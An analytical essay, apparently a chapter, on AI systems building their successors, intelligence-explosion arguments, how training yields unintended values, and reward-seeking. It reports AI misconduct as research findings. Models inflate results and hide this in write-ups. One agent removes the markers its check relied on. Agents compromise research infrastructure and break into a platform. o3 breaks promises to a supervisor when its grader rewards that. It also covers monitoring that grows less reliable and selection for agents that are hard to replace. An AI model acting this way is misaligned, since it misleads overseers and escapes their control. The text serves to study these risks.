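An AI system that works on its successor can change all of those things. It might propose a new training method, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. The product is a different model, often trained from new random weights, while the system that did the research stays the same. "Self-improvement" is a slightly misleading name for this, since the improvement happens across a line of models rather than within any one of them.

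### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 is about successors. It has four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual activities therefore surpasses them at designing machines.
3. It can design a better machine than humans could, and perhaps a better one than itself.
4. That machine is a better designer again, so the process repeats.

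Step 3 needs the word "perhaps" because a machine that is better than humans at design can't necessarily design a machine better than itself. Step 4 also leaves out how quickly the machines improve. Each generation has a better designer but may also face a harder problem, and the argument doesn't specify whether the designer's ability or the problem's difficulty grows faster.

If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years, so any number of generations fits within five years. If each takes 20% longer instead, the total grows without limit, and the tenth generation arrives after about 26 years.

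| Generation | Time it takes, if each is 20% quicker | Total so far | Time it takes, if each is 20% slower | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5th | 5 months | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 7.4 years |
| 10th | 49 days | 4.5 years | 5.2 years | 26 years |
| 20th | 5 days | 4.9 years | 32 years | 187 years |

No real machine could produce endless generations in five years, because training and testing a model take some minimum time. If the minimum were one month, the quicker series would reach that limit at the 13th generation, after about 4.7 years, and then continue at twelve generations a year. This would no longer be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but people would still find it very hard to follow.

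Endless generations also might not produce unlimited ability. If the first new generation were 10% better than its predecessor, the next 5% better, the next 2.5% and so on, the total improvement over the original would be only about 21%. An intelligence explosion requires both short generations and gains that don't shrink.

### Returns, compute and the hardest tasks

Whether each generation takes less time than the last depends first on the returns to research effort. Suppose each generation makes research *m* times as productive, while the next improvement of the same size takes *d* times as much work. The next generation then takes *d*/*m* times as long as the last. If productivity doubles and the work grows by 60%, the ratio is 1.6/2 = 0.8, so each generation takes 20% less time. If the work grows by 140%, the ratio is 2.4/2 = 1.2, so each takes 20% more. Ideas get harder to find in both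 cases, so that fact alone does not rule out an explosion.

Computer chips show how this could work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over roughly 21 doublings, that is about 15% more effort each time. If each doubling had also doubled the productivity of chip researchers, the next would have taken little more than half as long. Productivity did not rise this way because people did most of the research, and denser chips did not make them think faster. In AI research, the product can do the research itself, but nobody has a reliable figure for how quickly the effort needed for each improvement grows.

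Compute, the processing power available for experiments and training, is another limit. Even a large number of researchers cannot test their ideas without chips. In Cobb-Douglas, a common economic model, labour and compute can partly replace each other. If both matter equally, ten times as much labour with the same compute brings √10, or about 3.2, times as much progress. If neither can replace the other, the extra labour may bring no extra progress. More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, but new chips require factories, electricity and time.

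Tasks that machines cannot yet do also limit how much AI can speed up the work. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. Readers made this point in discussing an analysis of Anthropic's productivity by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If researchers spend half their time on things other than code, and those things are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output. But the limit rises quickly as AI takes over the last tasks, from ten times at 90% to a hundred times at 99%.

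The research institute Epoch AI has therefore tried to list the tasks. The first version of its list has more than sixty, in six groups from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Epoch AI rates how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Such a list helps researchers find the bottlenecks, but not measure how much each one slows overall progress.

### How much AI research AI does

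The 2026 evidence measures how much researchers use AI, how well AI does on research tasks, and how fast AI is progressing overall. Only the last is a direct measure of what the intelligence explosion depends on, and it is the hardest to obtain.

OpenAI has published the most detail on the use of AI agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including agents running side by side. The figure measures running time rather than output, so six hours an agent spends on a dead end count the same as six hours that lead to a better training method.

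OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeeded, using an AI classifier to judge tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over roughly the same period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Each experimenter ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown greatly, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

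Tests of AI research ability give mixed results that depend on how much of a researcher's job they include. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that includes nearly all of it. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a training technique. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye lowered that figure to 15% after adjusting for slower training and for gains outside the task's rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

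Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. People would have to check all the work of a system that does this, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

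Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but still didn't match its result. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. However, the test used only one human discovery, which had a large gain. It also didn't compare the models with other human researchers, most of whom might fail too if given the same task and budget.

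The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reached a similar conclusion in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. It argues that most tests use narrow tasks with answers a computer can check, while researchers often have to decide what counts as an answer. In its two case studies, agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

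Since 2025 METR has measured the length of task, in human working time, that the best models can complete. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Gains on checkable tasks are still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of them useful. Reinforcement learning would be expected to produce this gap, because it works best where a computer can supply the score.

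### Whether AI progress has sped up

A company could use agents everywhere without improving its models any faster. The most direct evidence that progress has accelerated is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the preceding year as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a wide range for the estimated speed-up, from about 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

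Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sources also disagree about the earlier period used in the published comparison. Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives it as the twelve months before October 2025. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

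Cotra estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI progress to double in speed. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms used to provide half of all progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If they provided two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and compute are equally important to finding better algorithms, research labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of that factor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

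Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker support than it looks. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. A METR trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) illustrates that difficulty. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. People may be no better at judging their own speed now, even though the tools have improved a lot.

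By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a model from its DeepMind laboratory, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. In the October report, about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

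The two statements are compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep up its pace, and AI could supply much of that effort without visibly speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen newer results than those in the report, or may have been promoting his company's products. Google's report does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic either, since the two assessments cover different companies and models. Still, if AI were already speeding up AI research in general, it would be odd for a laboratory with DeepMind's resources to see none of the effect.

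Even if METR is right about Anthropic, a single doubling of speed only halves the time to any given level of ability. An explosion requires faster progress to keep causing further acceleration. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" assumes that this happens and implies superintelligence within a year, but one year of data from one company can't confirm that assumption.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

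François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that I. J. Good misunderstood intelligence. Chollet sees it as the ability to solve particular kinds of problem in a particular environment, so there is no single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. He adds that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that a very clever person in isolation achieves little. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, he says, but this has taken billions of people and thousands of years.

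The point about civilisation resembles the culture objection to premise 1, and the same reply applies. AI systems can also work in groups and draw on human culture. If only a whole research community can improve itself, AI systems could eventually make up most of that community.

Chollet's argument about friction is harder to answer. He observes that self-improving systems meet bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and so tend to progress linearly or level off. His main example is science, which has absorbed exponentially growing effort and, in his view, made roughly linear progress. When one part of the process becomes faster, the slowest part still limits the overall speed. OpenAI's own account of 2026 describes the same mechanism. As automation advances, the least automatable tasks take up more of the researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Chollet would have predicted the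 absence of any significant acceleration at DeepMind, but not METR's finding, which suggests that for at least a year the gains at Anthropic outweighed the friction.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have offered very little. He cites the chip figures from Bloom, Jones and colleagues to argue that research productivity falls as easy ideas run out. He adds that bottlenecks and limited physical resources constrain growth, and that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear improvement in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

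The last point depends largely on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A player 400 points ahead can expect about ten times the opponent's score, and one 800 points ahead about a hundred times. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Such growth took chess programs from losing to amateurs to beating every human. General intelligence has no agreed scale on which to decide whether its growth is linear.

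Thorstad's argument about falling productivity makes sustained acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. As the chip example showed, acceleration stops only if new ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The 2026 evidence bears on this only slightly. A doubling at Anthropic would show that returns were high enough for one step, but the explosion Thorstad doubts requires high returns over many steps, even as the easy ideas run out and computing costs rise, so he could accept everything METR found and still doubt it.

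Fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg, argue that superintelligence will probably come through a series of breakthroughs rather than in one leap, according to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*. But they also write that "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out".

Premise 2 requires only that machines improve themselves beyond their makers' design. A series of slow generations could do that without an intelligence explosion, if each is better than the last and the gains do not dwindle. Chollet's and Thorstad's objections do not show that machines will stop near the human level. They bear mainly on how much time people would have. Over 26 years, people could study each generation before allowing it to build the next, but in the last months of the quicker series they would have almost no time to do so.

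### Control when machines build machines

Apart from its speed, self-programming could weaken human control because engineers no longer make, and may not even understand, the choices about data, scoring or design that they hand to an AI system. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 expert workshop that discussed this concern. Some observers expect automated research to make AI harder for people to understand and control, while others regard the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

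For now, OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions matter most for control. But a person who approves a plan based on a machine's summary depends on that summary being honest, and the write-ups in Owen and Bye's test were not honest. Similarly, when the Darwin Gödel Machine's makers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run a tool, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

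Companies also have commercial reasons to remove people from the process. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate research could gain a decisive advantage. A human who reviews every step becomes the bottleneck. Along with OpenAI's figures, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the essay *An Alien Mind*, had warned of the dangers. Prominent people at several laboratories have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

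OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can still slow this work down, though the effect may be only partial. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted one model, Astra. Compute for models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but work on other models used about 85% of the compute this freed, so total research of this kind hardly changed.

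The machines might have their own reason to go slowly. An AI system that has goals and builds a more capable successor has to ensure, as its own makers did, that the successor pursues the goals it wants. If it fails, the successor may work against it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would recognise this danger and hold back, for much the same reasons that people have to fear AI.

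The risk that an agent's goals will change depends on how it programs itself. If it edits only the tools around its model, the weights stay the same, so its goals, if it has any, probably change little. Further training changes the weights and could change the goals too. A successor that starts from random weights inherits nothing directly, so its maker would have to instil the goals from the beginning. Modest self-editing would therefore be a more cautious choice than the more radical redesign that Good had in mind.

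A system may not be cautious, though. It may build a successor because it was instructed to, without considering what the successor will pursue. It may also care that a task gets finished but not which model finishes it. And if rival systems are improving, waiting could be riskier for its goals than going ahead.

Passing on goals may also be easier for a machine than for an engineer. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with a visible connection to owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. A model could in principle pass on more consequential preferences this way, through data that looks meaningless to people inspecting it. But the effect appeared only when both models came from the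 same original, or from very similar ones, so it would not obviously help a machine designing a successor from scratch.

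## Whether machines can have values of their own

People have objected to Premise 3 since before anyone had built a computer, on the grounds that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to do. If that is right, any values a machine appears to have are its programmers' values.

### Doing only what the programmer orders

Ada Lovelace made the objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

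Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies to Lovelace. He answered the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone by saying that machines often surprised him, because knowing the instructions is different from having worked out everything that follows from them. He also suggested that instead of writing an adult mind, engineers might build a machine with something like a child's mind and educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. He thought the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so nobody would have ordered the resulting behaviour, at least not in Lovelace's sense.

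By the end of that decade, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that improved at checkers by playing. In 1959 he reported that after eight or ten hours of machine time it could play better than he could. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, took such programs as a warning. Its subheading describes machines developing unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, points out that Wiener distinguished these machines from the industrial ones of Samuel Butler's day. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to win a war game whose rules leave out something that matters to its country. It might then recommend a policy that wins "on points" and destroys the country. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water for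 him and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's or secondary ones it derives by the programmer's rules. He could imagine programs that change their own rules, and even machines that design better machines, but insisted that none of this could happen until someone had told the machine how to proceed. He does not seem to have softened his position, since his later comments on another of Wiener's papers, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

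Samuel was right that a computer carries out its program. But his argument counts an intention as the programmer's whenever it follows from the programmer's rules, even if the programmer neither wanted nor could have foreseen it. By that standard, the sorcerer's apprentice intended the flood. Samuel's objection is true as a claim about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but it gives no assurance that anyone will like that behaviour.

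### How training produces goals that nobody chose

Modern AI makes Samuel's position harder to apply, because engineers write the training procedure and the behaviour emerges from it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained network, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but they cannot fully explain how the whole network works. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

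Pachocki distinguishes two things that engineers might want from training. Goal alignment means that the system tries to accomplish its task, which includes working out what the user meant. Value alignment means that it holds to general principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions are unclear or it meets a situation unlike anything in training. Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. Goal alignment makes it look for that flight, and value alignment stops it from paying with a stranger's card details it found on the way, even though nobody thought to forbid this. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and sees the fundamental difficulty as generalisation, which is how a system carries what it learned into new situations.

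A simple video game shows how generalisation can go wrong. An agent scores a point for reaching a coin, and in all 1,000 training levels the coin sits at the right-hand end. Two rules would do equally well here:

| Rule the agent might learn | Score on 1,000 training levels | New level, with the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1,000 | Gets the coin |
| Run to the right | 1,000 | Runs away from the coin |

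Since both rules earn identical scores, training does not favour the first. When researchers ran a version of this experiment, their agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, and it competently avoided obstacles on its way to the wrong place. The same thing happens outside games. In one well-known case, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture.

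The usual remedy is to add cases in which the two rules lead to different behaviour. If the coin were somewhere else in 50 of the levels, running right would score about 950, and training would favour going to the coin. This helps only if the engineers think of the relevant cases beforehand, which is easy with one coin and much harder with an agent that has a web browser and access to a company's accounts.

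### Three senses of "own values"

Running right is a poor excuse for a value, and people who argue about premise 3 often mean quite different things by the word. There are at least three:

- conscious desires, so that the machine feels its wants as people do;
- stable tendencies to bring about some outcomes rather than others;
- goals that the machine would defend if someone tried to change them.

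Nobody knows how to test a machine for conscious desires, and asking it is nearly useless. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times while letting it choose the scores for its own answers. Before training, the model always denied having feelings. Many of the trained versions claimed to have them, and a few claimed to be suffering. Some of these versions also answered yes to almost any question, so Zhong had to filter them out. If a short training run can reverse the model's answer, then both the original denial and the later claims are little evidence of what it feels.

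Premise 3 needs only stable tendencies that the makers did not intend. Researchers commonly use words like "motivation" for stable tendencies. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, for example, uses the word for features inside a model that come between its input and its output, and explicitly excludes "felt desires".

A system can have a tendency without defending it. An agent that tends to run to the right won't resist retraining, because it has no representation of being retrained. To defend a goal, a system must be able to anticipate how training will change it, and there are early signs of this ability. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed a model reasoning, without being prompted to, that a bad action now might get reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. In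 their examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting what its developers wanted. A model could equally use this reasoning to protect something its developers didn't want, by behaving well until training was over. If premise 3 is true only of tendencies, engineers can hope to find the bad ones and train them away. This would be much harder with a system that defends its goals.

### Searle's objection

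In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle argued that computers manipulate symbols that mean something only to the people who use them. In his view, a chess computer does not know that it is playing chess and does not want to win. Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone they met, but he thought it unrealistic that a machine would set out to destroy people because of its own beliefs and desires, since it has none.

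The physicist Max Tegmark answers this kind of objection by imagining someone chased by a heat-seeking missile, who would not be reassured by the thought that machines can't have goals. Harm depends on what a system does, as Searle already concedes in his example of the robots. The missile example alone does not support premise 3, because the missile's goal is exactly the one its makers gave it. The agent in the coin example, however, pursued an outcome that its makers had not chosen, even though it presumably felt nothing.

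Searle's objection therefore matters a great deal for whether a machine deserves moral concern and whether it could feel contempt, but it doesn't make unintended behaviour less likely. I don't think the behavioural reply fully answers a more modest version of the objection.

A missile's behaviour is easy to predict because it has only one goal. A language model might instead have thousands of loosely connected habits, in which case saying that it wants something would help very little in predicting its behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, but calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". Experiments are needed to determine whether such habits amount to a value.

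### What the orthogonality thesis shows

People sometimes cite the orthogonality thesis to try to settle premise 3 without experiments. Bostrom's version is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

A chess program illustrates the idea. It estimates how good each position is and looks for moves that lead to high estimates. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the estimate, the program searches just as skillfully for ways to lose. The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a brilliant system whose only goal was to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence.

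Some philosophers object that a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. The orthogonality thesis allows for moral truths, but denies that being good at planning guarantees caring about them. In a related objection, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the case for superintelligence relies on general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of pursuing whatever goal one has. A machine that could do everything humans can do would be able to consider whether its goal was worth pursuing, but it would have to judge the goal by something it already cared about, and nothing guarantees that this would be human welfare.

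The thesis implies that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be wise enough to be kind. It does not establish how likely any combination of intelligence and goals is. A typist could in principle produce any string of letters, but nearly everything typists produce is in a human language. Similarly, the goals of trained models are not random draws from all possible goals, because the models learn from human writing and engineers score them on tasks that people want done. The thesis also leaves open whether a given machine has final goals at all.

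Zhong's 60 runs show how far a model can drift when that guidance is missing. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models included one loyal to the Party, one that loved the universe and one that called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project, and ordinary training does not let a model set its own scores. Researchers have to look at what ordinary training rewards to find out which goals are likely in practice.

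### Models that side with their grader

Training might reward a tendency to care about the scoring itself. In reinforcement learning, an automatic process called the grader scores a model's attempts. A reward-seeking model does what it expects the grader to reward, even when its users or makers want something else. Whenever the grader rewards what the makers intended, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model with the intended values. Moving the coin does not distinguish the two, because a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the scoring will go to the coin wherever it is.

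Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the measure was a simple difference:

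grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

The gap could range from 100 percentage points, for a model that always sided with the grader, to −100, for one that always sided with users. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs, so the model had no other reason to choose one style over the other. Højmark and colleagues conveyed the preferences through documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They set the grader against users in some versions and against OpenAI's leadership in others. As a check, they also trained models to please one known party, and the method correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

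They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

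A second experiment used a choice that matters more than punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
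| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the larger change is the fall to 9%. The model could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, describes the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

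This tendency fits premise 3's definition of a value rather well. OpenAI did not intend it, it grew stronger with training, and it guided the model's choices in situations the researchers invented. But these were unreleased versions without safety training, the tests were mostly about code, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. A wish to score well on the current task is also much narrower than the large-scale goals in Ngo's argument. A model might seek approval to protect such a goal, but the method cannot distinguish this from wanting the score for its own sake.

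The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A single course project can't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning will turn a model into a reward-seeker. The kind of training probably matters. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests, the average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

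### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula for a common method in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares their scores:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show a behaviour, Ā is the advantage of those attempts (how far they score above the group's average), κη is a constant that reflects the speed of learning, and Δθ is the boost to the behaviour. A behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts with an advantage of 1 gets the same boost as one that appears in 40% with an advantage of 0.05, since both products are 0.02. A behaviour that never appears gets no boost. The Beam developers found that a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning helped predict its tendencies afterwards,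 but that training could dramatically change how common they were.

The variety of tasks also matters. Suppose engineers can run 10,000 attempts. If every attempt is at the same kind of task, a trick that works only there gets 10,000 chances to improve. If they spread the attempts over 1,000 kinds of task, each local trick gets ten chances, while the habit of asking what the grader wants could still get all 10,000. *Physics of RL* models this mathematically, with reward-seeking competing against skills specific to each task. With enough variety, reward-seeking won even when it was very rare at the start. The result assumes that thinking about the grader brings higher scores on average, and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as the other skills do. *Physics of RL* calls several of the model's simplifications unrealistic and calls for experiments to test them.

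In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They test it on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could show whether variety has the effect that the toy model predicts.

Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking, but it would also favour other habits that work across many tasks, such as doing arithmetic or trying to do what the user wants. Variety alone therefore wouldn't favour bad habits over good ones. Reward-seeking has an advantage over good intentions only where the scoring is faulty, because a model can then score higher by exploiting the fault than by doing the job. Such faults are common enough to matter. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four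 games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. This suggests that engineers could weaken reward-seeking by repairing their graders, but the repairs get harder as the tasks become too difficult for people to check.

### Training on written principles

Developers also train against such tendencies directly. They write a document describing how a model should behave, which OpenAI calls a spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, and another model scores the behaviour against it. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case and a core part of how companies make today's assistants.

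The best numbers come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Many of the tests were unlike the training, so the models had learned something broader than a list of forbidden acts. Improvements of this size would be hard to explain if unintended values were an inevitable result of training.

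Reward-seeking complicates the result, because a model that behaved well only to get a high score would also improve on such tests. Højmark and colleagues note that the training in this earlier study generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model was being tested.

The method has also failed outside tests of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people into giving them access, but they did other things that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. He blames the method's dependence on the situations that training covers. The agents seem more likely to have learned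 the intended values for only some situations than to have had a rival set of values.

A second approach uses the model's training text to give it a good character, so that it behaves well by imitating that kind of personality. Pachocki thinks this doesn't survive enough later training on very hard objectives. The model may keep producing thoughts that sound principled while learning to bend them towards whatever achieves the goal, and he believes another company's model probably did this in recent security incidents.

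Neither failure shows that the problem is permanent. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he is unsure that alignment will improve faster than capabilities. He also says that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, so developers have to learn what values a model has by observing it. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The company avoids scoring that reasoning so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But its own evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do much more without writing their reasoning down.

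## Whether competition would make machines selfish

Natural selection, like training, could give machines values that nobody chose, which provides a second argument for premise 3. Suppose AI agents differ slightly in how hard they are to replace. The ones that are hardest to replace stay in use longest, and engineers base more of their next agents on them. After enough rounds, most agents would be hard to replace, even if no engineer wanted this and no grader rewarded it.

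People who worry about this route say it would make machines selfish, meaning that they would have traits that help them persist or multiply at the expense of others, whatever their motives. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get into a grazing animal's liver. Without any malice, it makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where such an animal is likely to eat it.

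### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that are together enough for natural selection:

- variation: individuals differ from one another;
- inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble the ones they come from;
- differences in reproduction: some variants leave more successors than others.

Nothing in the list requires genes or living things. How well AI fits depends on what one counts as an individual.

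| Individual | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
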